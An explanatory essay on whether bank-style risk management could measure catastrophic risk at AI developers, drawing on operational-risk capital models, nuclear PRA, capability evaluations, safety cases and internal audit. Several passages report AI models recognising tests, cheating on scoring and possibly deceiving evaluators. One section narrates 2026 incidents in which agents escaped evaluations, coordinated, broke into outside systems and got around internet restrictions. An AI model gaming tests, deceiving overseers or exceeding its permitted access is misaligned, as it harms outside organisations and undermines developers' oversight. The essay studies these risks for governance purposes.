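Banks also used expert scenarios, in which specialists met to imagine losses that the bank had never suffered and judge how large they might be. US regulators worried that banks would understate these losses to hold less capital, and banks widely believed that regulators would let a scenario raise the capital requirement but never lower it. Fixing a weakness after a large loss also didn't keep a bank's required capital from rising, because the loss stayed in its data.

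Ames and Schuermann worked at Oliver Wyman, a consulting firm, and Scott contributed under a consulting arrangement with State Street. Capital requirements depend on a bank's risk-weighted assets, and operational risk made up 32% of State Street's, the highest share among the eight US banks in the paper. Their complaint that US rules required too much capital therefore deserves some suspicion, but their argument that the estimates were unstable is easier to trust because it follows from the mathematics.

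In March 2016 the Basel Committee proposed dropping the approach. According to its *Standardised Measurement Approach for operational risk* (2016), the models were too complex, and banks built them so differently that their results were hard to compare. This added to the variation in banks' capital figures and eroded confidence in them.

The committee did not say that the estimates were wrong, and it could hardly have shown this for any one bank. By the zero-event formula, a bank would need about 3,000 years of losses within its estimate to confirm that losses exceed it less than once in 1,000 years.

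The replacement is a single formula that combines figures from a bank's accounts with its past losses. It does not try to estimate the rare loss from the bank's own circumstances. Some specialists objected that the formula was insensitive to risk, and wanted to keep internal models and standardise them.

### How nuclear engineers calculate an accident

In the early 1970s, US officials wanted to know the chance of a major reactor accident, but no commercial reactor had ever had one. As Wellock recounts in *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, proposed calculating the probabilities of the many chains of component failures that could lead to an accident and adding them together.

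The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses probabilistic risk assessment to examine what can go wrong, how likely it is and what would follow, according to the NRC's *Probabilistic Risk Assessment (PRA)*. Analysts start with an initiating event that disturbs the plant, such as a power cut. An event tree then traces what happens if each safety system works or fails, and a fault tree breaks each system's failure down into failures of its parts. For each path that ends in damage to the reactor core, analysts multiply the frequency of the initiating event by the probabilities of the failures that follow. Adding the results for all such paths gives the core damage frequency.

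Suppose a plant loses outside power once every 20 years. It has two backup generators, each of which fails to start 2% of the time, and a pump that needs no electricity and fails 5% of the time. Damage to the core requires all of them to fail:

0.05 × 0.02 × 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.000001, or once in a million years

Analysts can estimate this number without watching the plant for a million years. A few thousand test starts at many plants would give a fairly good estimate of how often generators fail, and power cuts are common enough to count.

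The calculation needs identifiable parts, measurable failure rates, and a complete list of the paths to an accident. A path that nobody thought of adds nothing to the total, however likely it is. Analysts must also know how failures are related. If both generators are in the same basement and a flood or a maintenance error disables them together in 1 of every 200 power cuts, the accident is about 14 times more likely than if they failed independently. Multiplying the separate failure rates leaves out such shared causes, which always makes the plant look safer than it is.

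The first full study, WASH-1400, took three years and cost $3 million. According to the NRC's own history, *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011), limited data left the results uncertain, but the study's summary presented very low accident probabilities with more confidence than the data justified. After heavy criticism, the NRC appointed outside reviewers led by the physicist Harold Lewis. In their 1978 report, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues praised the method but called some of the calculations "indefensible," as quoted in the NRC's history.

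Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, which defends WASH-1400's estimates of reactor risk, concluded that the study had probably overstated the average risk by a factor of 12 and could not have understated it by as much as a factor of 4. But it also found that the stated range of uncertainty was too narrow by a factor of 13, which suggests that engineers who knew the parts of a reactor well could still be much too sure of their estimate of the total risk.

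An AI model has no list of parts with known failure rates. The safeguards around it, such as filters and access controls, are more like the parts of a reactor because a developer can test each one many times. But people search for ways around a filter, and a method that defeats one safeguard may defeat the next. Multiplying the safeguards' failure rates could therefore underestimate the chance that they all fail, by even more than it did for the generators.

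### When the business disputes the estimate

A risk officer's limit restrains the business only if the business accepts the estimate behind it or has no power to reject it. Suppose a risk officer thinks the yearly chance of a catastrophe is 5%, while the head of research thinks it is 1 in 10,000. Five years without a catastrophe would occur 77% of the time if the officer is right and more than 99.9% of the time if the head of research is right. Such a record is consistent with both estimates, so the company's decision depends on who has the burden of proof. A release will go ahead if the officer must show that it is dangerous, but will be blocked if the head of research must show that it is safe.

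The same problem arises when a model produces a range. An executive at the bank with three equally good estimates could have accepted the $500 million figure and called the $5 billion one alarmist, and the risk officer would have had no data to prove the executive wrong.

Banks also have reasons to prefer low risk estimates. Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2016), in *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, found that when a bank's equity capital fell, its losses exceeded its reported risk levels substantially more often in the next quarter. They concluded that banks understate their trading risk when capital is short. JPMorgan's investment unit and Silicon Valley Bank lowered their reported risk by changing a model or an assumption.

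Ames and colleagues suggest that regulators, rather than banks, make the most disputed choices. Regulators could set the parameter that determines how large rare losses get and let each bank estimate the other parameters from its own data. Or banks could estimate a more common loss, such as the one they exceed in 5% of years, and multiply it by a number that regulators set. Both methods would make it harder for the business to argue the figure down after a limit has started to cost money, though they wouldn't make the estimate of a once-in-1,000-years loss more accurate. An AI developer's board could agree on a measure in advance for the same reason.

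A fixed measure can also give staff little reason to build better safeguards if it does not account for them, and staff may shift risk to activities it does not cover. Hard size limits like those UBS rejected have similar faults, but they do not require an estimate of how likely a loss is.

The work of producing an estimate may be more useful to a risk officer than the estimate itself. Ames and colleagues say that scenario meetings often gave banks new ideas for controlling a risk, even though regulators did not trust the resulting figures. Similarly, a plant manager who learns from the reactor calculation that one flood could disable both generators can move one of them, even if the estimated one-in-a-million chance of an accident is wrong.

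## What can an AI developer's risk function measure?

A risk officer at an AI developer can find out what a model does in a test and count the control failures that staff have noticed. Neither measure gives the probability of a catastrophe. To help assess that risk, researchers have asked experts to estimate losses, and developers have written arguments that their models are safe enough. Both methods rely heavily on judgement. The officer can attach a limit or a condition to most of these measures, but few of them restrain tail risk directly.

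### Capability evaluations

A capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something that might contribute to harm, such as exploiting a software flaw or solving problems in a virology laboratory. The developer's staff or outside evaluators give the model a set of tasks and score the results. Most developers compare the results with a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which they have said stronger safeguards are necessary.

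A company can easily set a limit on a test score. For example, it could decide to release no model that scores above 60% on a hacking test without extra protection. That rule limits capability, whereas a bank's trading limits restrict how much its traders may bet. Drawing on a workshop with 22 experts, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that test results are most useful for showing whether a capability exists. The harm that follows also depends on who wants to misuse the model and how well their targets defend themselves.

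Developers define most thresholds in words. A model crosses one of Anthropic's thresholds if it can "significantly help" people with a basic technical background make and use chemical or biological weapons that could do catastrophic damage. Someone has to decide how much help is significant, and Anthropic says it cannot yet give much detail in advance about which tests would settle the question.

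Crossing a threshold also has different consequences at different companies. Some developers treat it as a reason to stop development or withhold a model, while others add a prescribed set of safeguards, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026).

Tests can also miss some of a model's abilities. Evaluators may give the model fewer attempts, less computing power or worse tools than its users will. A model that solves a task on 5% of attempts will probably fail a single attempt, but a user who tries 50 times has a 92% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.95^50). The EU's Code of Practice requires developers to allow a safety margin for such errors, but Ziosi and colleagues find that developers often leave it out.

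Outside evaluators can check the developer's tests only if they have enough access. Ziosi and colleagues cite research suggesting that evaluators who can examine only a model's outputs detect fewer risks than those with deeper access. In early audits of AI systems, the developer often chose and paid the assessor, and could sometimes block publication of bad results.

### Tests that models recognise, outgrow or cheat

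A model that detects it is being tested may behave better than it otherwise would. Anthropic warns in its policy that models may become better at detecting and manipulating tests, and gives this as a reason it cannot guarantee that it will always have a convincing argument that they are safe.

Suppose a model recognises 80% of tests and behaves well in all of them, but misbehaves in 5% of the situations it takes to be real. Staff would measure a misbehaviour rate of 1%, when they should expect 5% after release. Running more tests of the same kind would make the estimate more precise but would not correct this error.

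Test suites can also become too easy. METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time. Task length is how long a skilled person would need. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. An early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had already reached at least 16 hours. A risk officer who had set a limit of 40 hours could not have told from these tasks whether the model was above or below it.

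METR had also corrected its method in March 2026, which lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%. This was an honest correction, but it could have moved a model from slightly over a limit to under it without any change to the model.

A model's test score can depend on how the evaluator counts cheating. Suppose a model solves 50 of 100 tasks honestly, cheats on 20 by finding the expected answers, and fails the other 30. It scores 70% if cheating counts as success, 50% if cheating counts as failure, and about 63% if the evaluator excludes the 20 tasks. If the limit is 60%, the model exceeds it unless cheating counts as failure.

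None of the scoring rules is clearly right. Cheating does not demonstrate the ability the task was meant to test, but a model that can break into the scoring system has demonstrated a different ability that the risk officer should know about. It is probably safest to report cheating separately and choose the scoring rule before anyone sees the results.

### Turning test scores into expected losses

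A quantitative risk model tries to estimate the harm that a capability would lead to. SaferAI, a research organisation, led one of the most detailed attempts. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, estimated how much AI would add to the damage from nine kinds of cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. For each kind of attack, they multiplied four factors:

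expected yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

Suppose 100 groups each make ten attempts a year, 5% of the attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $200,000. The expected damage is $10 million a year. If AI raised each of the four factors by half, the expected damage would rise about fivefold (1.5^4 ≈ 5.1), to $51 million a year.

The researchers first used threat reports and past cases to estimate each factor for a world in which attackers got no useful help from AI. An expert reviewed each model. They broke the attacks into steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' tactics, and assumed that an attack succeeds only if every step does. An attack with five steps that each succeed 80% of the time would therefore have a 33% chance of success.

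They then linked the factors to two sets of test tasks. Cybench contains 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench contains 40 real software flaws for which companies had offered rewards. The researchers selected tasks of increasing difficulty and, for each one, asked what value each factor would take if attackers had an AI system that could solve tasks up to that difficulty. Finally, they simulated many possible outcomes. Each simulation took all its factor estimates from one expert, so that an expert who was pessimistic about one factor could remain pessimistic about the rest.

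### Nine experts and five imaginary ones

Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. Each of the nine had to give 50 sets of estimates for one scenario, ransomware attacks on small firms. Each set included a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and the expert's confidence that the true value lay between them. The experts discussed their differences in an online workshop and then revised their estimates.

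This process takes weeks or months, so the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five cybersecurity experts with different backgrounds for the other eight scenarios. A human expert looked for implausible answers.

In seven of the nine scenarios, the best AI systems of the time raised expected damage above the level without AI. A system that could solve all the selected tasks raised it further. The human experts expected much more additional damage from ransomware than the simulated experts did, in some cases more than ten times as much. The simulated experts' probability estimates were on average within 6% of the human ones, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower.

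The human experts also disagreed most about quantities, and their disagreement grew as the tasks got harder. Multiplying the estimates compounds this disagreement. If one expert's estimate is twice another's on each of the four factors, their totals will differ by a factor of 16.

An expert whose estimate is far from everyone else's should usually be less certain of it. Murray and colleagues tested this by measuring the correlation between each expert's distance from the group average and the width of that expert's range. The correlation varied from 0.08 to 0.8 and averaged 0.38, so some experts were outliers without being noticeably less confident. One expert's figure for a world with AI was only a third of the figure without it, apparently because the expert had overlooked the starting value.

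### Where the tail went

In two scenarios, espionage and ransomware attacks on large firms, current AI seemed to reduce expected damage. This was partly because the simulated experts thought that AI tools would mislead skilled attackers and slow them down. The other reason was a side effect of how the researchers calculated averages. For quantities, the average was

(lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

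Suppose an attack will most likely cost $1 million but could cost anything from nothing to $20 million, with an average of $4 million. A simulated expert then raises the most likely cost to $1.1 million but gives a range of only $0.5 million to $2 million. The average falls to $1.15 million, although the expert thinks a typical attack has become more expensive. The simulated experts often gave ranges that were too narrow, which removed the worst cases from the estimate.

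The human experts' estimates had much heavier tails. For ransomware attacks on small firms, the average damage was higher than at least three-quarters of the simulated outcomes, because a few enormous losses raised it. The average therefore depended mainly on the experts' guesses about events that few of them could have seen.

Even the human estimates do not measure tail risk. The experts gave ranges for average yearly damage, and Murray and colleagues think that asking separately about extreme losses would have been more accurate. The researchers also assumed that attackers have full access to the AI system and that defenders do not improve, which probably biases the estimates upward. Their models exclude entirely new kinds of attack, which biases the estimates downward. They advise against using their exact figures for decisions.

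A risk officer could still set a limit on expected damage, but when expert estimates vary sixteenfold, one expert might put an AI model far below the limit and another might put the same AI model far above it. Using the risk model to compare safeguards makes more sense. If AI makes one step of an attack much easier, the officer can ask for a safeguard at that step without settling the total expected damage.

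Jackson and colleagues describe another type of model, which estimates the probability that harm will exceed a given level. That is closer to what a board wants to know about tail risk. But the modeller has to estimate the dependence between each pair of factors, and the number of pairs grows quickly, from ten for five factors to 45 for ten. Most current models instead assume that the factors are independent.

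### Forecasts of an epidemic

Forecasts about biological weapons give a probability of catastrophe. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts and 22 people with strong forecasting records estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match the best team of virologists on a test about laboratory problems.

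OpenAI's o3 model had already reached that level by April 2025, although most participants had not expected it until after 2030. Experts who were wrong by at least five years about when a model would pass the test may also be wrong about what passing it implies, so a risk officer who concludes from the survey that the yearly risk is already 1.5% could be mistaken.

A later study by the same institute suggests that they might be. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* found that forecasters overestimated how much AI would improve people's performance in a laboratory trial in mid-2025, whereas they had underestimated AI on a written test. The median forecast for the trial was 27%, but the actual result was 5%. After seeing the trial's results and each other's forecasts, they agreed more closely about the risk of an epidemic, but most lowered their estimates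 only slightly.

The first survey is more useful on safeguards. The median expert put the yearly risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make an influenza virus. The estimate fell to 0.4% with protections against model misuse and mandatory screening of orders for synthetic genetic material. Both figures may be too high, but the experts thought these safeguards would remove most of the added danger.

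GovAI's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* shows how expected values can mislead a board. The report estimates that if AI enabled another ten in every 100 science graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and helped them plan an attack, the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might rise from 0.15% to 1%. It puts the additional expected deaths at 12,000 a year, which implies about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic. In 99 years out of 100, nobody would die in such an epidemic. GovAI's web summary gives a smaller increase, from 0.1% to 0.6%, and the report's reviewers were highly uncertain.

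### Safety cases and risk reports

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. It puts the burden of proof on the people who want to release the system rather than on the risk officer.

In its recommendations for the whole industry, Anthropic's policy calls for "a strong argument" instead of a maximum probability. It recommends that developers whose AI systems have wide access to sensitive assets argue that those systems will not carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely. At first the argument may rely mainly on the systems' limited abilities. As the systems improve, developers will probably need to restrict their access, monitor them, review the code they write and collect evidence that they are not inclined to deceive people.

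The strength of a safety case depends on how its claims combine. If it needs four independent claims to be true, and each has a 95% chance of being true, the whole argument has only an 81% chance of holding (0.95^4). A backup safeguard makes the argument stronger, but both safeguards may share a weakness. For example, both could seem more effective than they are if staff tested them on a model that had recognised the tests.

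Ziosi and colleagues question whether safety cases suit frontier AI. Engineers developed the method for mature technologies, and it becomes less useful when risks are numerous, poorly defined or hard to model. A safety case cannot rule out a danger its writers did not think of, so a long and well-organised one may give directors more confidence than it should.

The authors may also collect evidence for the conclusion their employer wants. A risk function could reduce this risk by writing the opposing case and giving both cases to the board.

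A safety case is an argument and has no numerical limit, but a company can attach conditions to it. The company might refuse to release a model while a serious objection remains unanswered. It might also say in advance what would make the safety case lapse, such as giving the model new tools or finding that a safeguard the argument relies on had failed. These rules would be harder to bend than a general promise to be careful, though someone would still have to decide which objections are serious.

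Anthropic's Risk Reports cover more than a safety case for one danger. They have to explain how the models' abilities, the ways they could cause harm and the company's safeguards fit together. They also have to assess the overall risk and whether the benefits to the world justify it. If the assessment is only in words, though, directors may not notice a gradual increase, because a risk described as "low" in both March and September could have doubled in between.

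Anthropic acknowledges that companies may disagree about what makes a risk assessment good, and would prefer third parties to judge the arguments. It also warns that AI systems may soon do much of the research behind a risk assessment, and that they could manipulate the evidence about themselves if they are capable of deception. A risk officer at an AI developer, unlike one at a bank, would then need to know which evidence people had checked without the help of the models under assessment.

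### What happened when agents got out

The 2026 incidents in which AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic entered other organisations' systems are the closest thing the industry has to loss data for agents that escape control.

The largest known case began on 11 July, when OpenAI agents in a hacking evaluation attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The attack lasted until 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it publicly on 16 July. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI did not discover that its own agents were probably responsible until 20 July, four days after that disclosure.

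METR published an independent investigation on 26 August, about six weeks after the attack. It found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents had joined the attack. They seem to have done so mainly to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked, so an attempt to measure a dangerous ability had caused harm.

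On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured evaluations, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The earliest of these evaluations took place in April, at least three months before the disclosure. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic said it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Anthropic disclosed a fourth case in September.

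OpenAI was faster to disclose that one of its agents had got around its internet restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot on 20 September. It reported the incident within five days, according to the Press Trust of India. But the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026) that OpenAI had also just disclosed that its agents had probed US government websites over the summer.

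### Can near misses serve as loss data?

The number of reported incidents depends on how hard a company looks for them. Suppose agents at one developer escape from tests 10 times in a year and staff detect and report nine of the escapes, while agents at another escape 30 times and staff detect and report only six. The second company looks safer in a public database, and a regulator who set a limit on reported incidents would punish the first.

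Public records have further gaps. Ziosi and colleagues note that the main databases of AI incidents rely on voluntary reports and do not work well together. Jackson and colleagues point out that it is often hard to tell how much AI contributed to an incident, and that systems for tracking software flaws usually do not record whether AI was involved. As more attackers use AI, attacks made without AI will also become harder to find for comparison.

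A risk officer inside a company can at least divide the number of escapes by the number of agent runs to estimate how often agents escape. Three escapes in 60,000 independent runs give a rate of one in 20,000, with a 95% range from about one in 97,000 to one in 7,000. But runs are not independent if agents work together. The attack on Hugging Face could count as one incident or as 700, and that choice would greatly change the estimated rate.

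Small incidents may also reveal little about catastrophes. An escape from a test is evidence about the risk of a disaster that would begin the same way, because both require the same controls to fail, but it is almost no evidence about whether someone will use a model to make a biological weapon. Even for escapes, most of the uncertainty is about what a more capable agent would do afterwards, and the behaviour of agents that were trying to find out how their test worked is weak evidence about that.

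Near misses are therefore better evidence about controls than about losses. If a developer keeps looking for them, they can provide something like the failure rates that nuclear engineers collect for pumps and generators. To test how reliably it detects escapes, the developer could stage harmless ones without warning the staff who monitor its agents. If the staff detect 17 out of 20, the true detection rate for escapes of that kind is probably between 62% and 97%.

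A risk officer can set a minimum detection rate and a maximum time for staff to notice an escape. Neither limit requires an estimate of the chance of a catastrophe, and both give staff a reason to search harder. A limit on the number of incidents could give them a reason to search less.

### What the review of open problems leaves unresolved

Ziosi and colleagues list 15 open questions about analysing and evaluating risks. They attribute five to a lack of scientific consensus and six to a poor fit between AI and established risk management. For the other four, there is broad agreement on what companies or regulators should do, but they have not done it. These are independent outside assessment, monitoring after release, consistent criteria for accepting risk, and proper oversight of models that a company uses internally. A risk officer could start on these without waiting for better science.

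Oversight of internal use may be the most urgent thing to measure. Developers often use their most advanced systems internally before releasing them, and outsiders know little about how they decide to do so. A risk function that reviewed only public releases would have missed the 2026 incidents.

Adding up different risks is a harder problem. Developers mostly consider each risk separately when deciding whether it is acceptable. If a company accepts five independent risks that each have a 0.5% chance of causing a catastrophe in a year, its total risk is about 2.5% a year, which its directors might have rejected. In other industries, a company can sometimes take on a new risk if it has reduced another by at least as much. It is unclear whether this would make sense for AI, where directors might have to weigh an epidemic against a loss of privacy.

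The same difficulty arises in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts. The experts estimated how likely each risk was to cause harm at each level of severity over five years, across ten kinds of harm. To put the ten kinds of harm on one scale, someone has to decide, for example, how many deaths are as bad as the systematic suppression of voters.

There is also no agreed way to combine test scores, incident reports and expert estimates into one measure of risk. A single score can hide the uncertainty in its parts, so for now a board is probably better off seeing the measures separately. Malcolm Murray of SaferAI co-wrote the cyberattack study, the workshop paper and the review, so this advice has less independent support than it may seem to.

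### A one-page report to the board

The table shows what a risk officer might give the directors of an imaginary developer each quarter. All the figures are invented.

| Measure | This quarter | Limit or condition | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology test | Matches the best expert team | Extra safeguards required at this level; now in use | Strong for the score, weak for real-world danger |
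| Length of task completed half the time | At least 16 hours | 40 hours | Too weak to show whether the model is over the limit |
| Misbehaviour in tests | 1% of tests | 2% | Weak, because the model recognised most of the tests |
| Expected extra damage from ransomware | $20 million to $320 million a year | $100 million a year | Weak, because experts differ by a factor of 16 |
| Safety case for the next release | One serious objection unanswered | No serious objection unanswered | Moderate: an outside reviewer checked it, but it relies partly on the misbehaviour tests |
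| Agents that escaped from tests | Three detected in 60,000 runs | Board told of each within a day | Strong for detected escapes, none for undetected ones |
| Staged escapes detected within an hour | 17 of 20 | 19 of 20 | Moderate, because there were only 20 |
| Yearly chance of a catastrophe | Staff estimates range from 0.01% to 5% | None | Very weak |

The company is outside its limits on the safety case and on staged escapes. Its managers can deal with both by answering the objection to the safety case and improving their monitoring, even though nobody knows the chance of a catastrophe. The ransomware estimate is harder to judge because the experts' range extends both above and below the limit. The directors would have to decide in advance whether to use the middle of that range or its upper end, and a board worried about tail risk should choose the upper end.

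## Would a bank-style risk function work at an AI developer?

A bank-style risk function would need changes before it could do much to reduce catastrophic risk at an AI developer. It would have far fewer decisions to check than at a bank, which helps. But the worst losses would fall on people outside the company, and no financial reserve could absorb them. Researchers have proposed several versions for AI developers, and the main proposals do not let the head of the function stop a release.

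### What researchers have proposed

The idea of internal audit at AI developers is recent. In 2023 Jonas Schuett and several colleagues surveyed experts on good practice at companies trying to build artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most mental work), and internal audit was a small part of the survey. When Schuett later made the full case for internal audit, he knew of no other study that had mentioned it at such companies.

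Schuett starts from the problem that part-time directors depend on executives for information, and executives may tell them what they want to hear. A chief risk officer (CRO) tells the board how large the risks are, while a head of internal audit tells it how far to trust the CRO's reports. Schuett also lists several ways tests for dangerous capabilities could mislead a board. The company may never run the right test, or laboratory results may not carry over to the real world. The people who built the model may explain away a bad result, and a future model might deceive its testers.

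Auditors could sit in on meetings where staff discuss test results, and could interview staff and read documents to check whether a company follows its safety framework. Schuett thinks this check is necessary because a pause costs so much that everyone involved has a reason to conclude that the safeguards are good enough. He cites studies that link internal audit with better financial results, stronger controls and less fraud at other companies. These studies measure everyday business outcomes, so they are weak evidence about tail risk.

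*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes three areas that auditors could examine. The first is the model itself, for example whether tests reflect what it can do. The second is the systems around the model, such as access controls and monitoring. The third is governance, meaning who may approve a release, override a rule or raise an alarm.

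Auditing the model gives the most direct evidence of danger. It also costs the most and interferes most with releases, and its findings go out of date fastest because people keep finding new ways around safeguards. Gomez and colleagues expect an audit of governance to stay valid longest, since companies seldom change who has authority. That may be optimistic, given that Anthropic went from version 3.0 of its policy to version 3.4 in about five months.

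They see advantages in employing a head of internal audit and hiring outside specialists for particular jobs, so that the most sensitive information can stay with employees. Timing is harder because developers release a major model roughly every 110 days. A company with an annual audit could release three models before the auditors came back.

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) includes a role for a chief risk officer (CRO). Under the framework, a company first sets a risk tolerance, such as at most a 10% chance per year that a model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. It then chooses a measurable sign of danger and decides how strong its safeguards must be once a model shows that sign. In a hypothetical example, a model that scores 60% on the hacking test Cybench needs a certain standard of security to keep the yearly chance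 of $500 million in damage below 1%. If the company cannot meet that standard, it must pause development.

Named senior managers own the risks and make the decisions. The chief risk officer (CRO) and a central risk team advise and challenge them and track the risks, but make no risk decisions themselves. The CRO therefore has no veto, and the company stops only if a rule it agreed to in advance requires it. Somebody still has to say that the model has triggered the rule, and an executive could dispute that because, as Campos and colleagues admit, test scores are hard to connect to probabilities with current methods.

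Their best idea is probably that companies should do most of this work before the final training run, when no launch date is pressing and there is still time to build safeguards. An objection at that stage is much less disruptive than one raised in the week of a release.

### How an AI developer differs from a bank

A bank's shareholders bear a large part of its losses, but most of the harm from an AI catastrophe would fall on outsiders. Suppose a release would earn a developer $2 billion and carries a 1% chance of a disaster that costs the world $500 billion. If the company is worth $100 billion, its shareholders can lose no more than that. Their expected loss is $1 billion, so the release looks like a good bet to them, but everyone else bears an expected loss of $4 billion. Even a risk function that knew the exact odds would advise directors who care only about shareholders to go ahead.

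The most serious problem with copying banks is that a risk officer holds a company to the risk appetite its board has chosen. If that appetite is too high for the public's good, better risk management will not lower it. Campos and colleagues would prefer regulators to set the tolerance, as they do in aviation. The US Federal Aviation Administration allows a catastrophic failure less than once in a billion flight hours, or about once in 114,000 years of continuous flying by one aircraft. When Campos and colleagues wrote, no AI developer had explicitly set a comparable limit for itself. Anthropic and OpenAI both have bodies meant to look beyond shareholders' interests, so their boards may be more cautious than boards that consider only shareholders, but nobody has tested that in a serious dispute.

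A bank's capital can absorb losses that its chief risk officer failed to predict. If the officer expects the bank to lose at most $2 billion and it loses $5 billion, a bank with $10 billion of capital survives and can correct its model. No AI developer can hold a reserve against an epidemic. This makes it more important to have someone who can object beforehand, but that person's job is also harder because there may be no chance to correct a mistake.

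Without capital, the risk officer also cannot charge each team for the risks it takes, as a bank can with its trading desks. Campos and colleagues suggest a "risk budget" that a developer would divide among its models' capabilities. A team improving a model's coding skills, for example, would use up part of the allowance for cyberattacks. But experts would have to guess how much the team had used, whereas a bank can calculate a desk's capital charge from prices and positions. A gradual release is a more practical buffer. If a few hundred customers get the model first, the company can discover some mistakes while they are small, though this doesn't protect against a model that escapes during training.

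A bank that refuses a bad trade avoids the loss even if a competitor takes the trade instead. At an AI developer, how much rivals matter depends on the danger. If a model might escape its developer's control during training, stopping the training removes that risk whatever other companies do. If the fear is that criminals will use the model, and a rival will release a similar one in two months, refusing to release it delays the danger by two months. At a 1% yearly chance of catastrophe, that delay reduces the risk by about 0.17 percentage points. A risk officer is therefore likely to reduce the risk of accidents inside the company more than the risk of misuse by customers.

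Both leading developers have said that some of these decisions should be made outside the company. In its blueprint for a federal framework, OpenAI writes that no single lab should decide the pace of AI innovation. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, called for compulsory third-party testing and a government agency that could block or withdraw a dangerous model, as The Decoder reported. A rule that applied to every developer would remove the disadvantage of stopping alone, though a company also gives up less by calling for such a rule than it would by stopping.

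Any reporting line to the directors is weaker when founders control the board. If the directors owe their seats to the founders, an officer who loses an argument with a founder and appeals to the board is in effect appealing to the founders.

The people who best understand an AI model are often the ones building it, so a developer may have to choose between an insider with a stake in the model and an outsider who may not see what is wrong with it. Schuett finds that few candidates know both AI and auditing, and suggests that developers train auditors in AI and AI specialists in auditing. But an officer can ask how many staged escape attempts the monitors caught, or why nobody reran a failed test, without knowing how to train a model.

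The best reason to think that a risk function could do better at an AI developer than at a bank is that it would have far fewer decisions to review. Traders at a large bank can make thousands of trades a day, so risk staff have to rely on limits and spot checks. A developer that releases three or four major models a year can give its risk team weeks to examine each one. A release also has a date and a person who gives the final order, so it is easy to add a required signature.

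Requiring a risk officer's approval would do less to prevent incidents like those of 2026, when agents broke out during tests and training, because companies run too many evaluations for an officer to study each one. Companies could feasibly require approval for the largest training runs and for any test that gives agents hacking tools and a possible route to the internet. For everything else, the risk function would have to use limits and monitoring, as a bank's does.

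### Objections to a risk officer

Appointing a risk officer may only make a company feel safer. According to Pernell, Jung and Dobbin's licensing theory, bank managers watched their own risks less once somebody else had the job. MIRI's *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* makes a related criticism of five AI developers' safety frameworks. MIRI, a research institute that has long warned of human extinction from AI, sees a systemic miscalibration in the industry and wants frameworks to allow for threats that nobody yet understands. A quarterly table of risk measures could give directors the same unwarranted confidence, particularly if it omits the worst danger.

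A good critic can, however, reduce confidence in a risk assessment. In May 2026, METR reviewed a section of Anthropic's February Risk Report and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). The report relied partly on a survey about how people used the model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size, its wording and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers to such questions. METR also thought the argument did not account for the possibility that AI could substantially speed up AI research at an earlier stage.

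That criticism looked more plausible after METR estimated in November that progress at Anthropic had doubled in speed (range 1.3 to 3 times). But METR also made the criticism, so the estimate is not independent confirmation. The review came about three months after the report. An officer inside the company could have made the same points before the chief executive approved the report, although one who had helped write it might not have wanted to.

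The objection that a risk function could be captured is harder to answer. Schuett warns that senior managers find informal ways to influence formally independent auditors, and they would do the same with a risk officer. Events at OpenAI show how contact with outside critics can become risky for staff. In October 2026 the company dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. According to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a repost of a CNBC report, two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this. Balesni said his former colleagues were afraid to speak.

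Balesni has a dispute with his former employer, and the public cannot see the evidence. But if he is right about the fear, it would also hamper a risk officer, who has to learn most things from staff. Requiring the board's consent to dismiss the officer would not protect the staff who talk to the officer. The company would also have to say clearly which information staff may share with the risk function, and let them share it without asking their manager.

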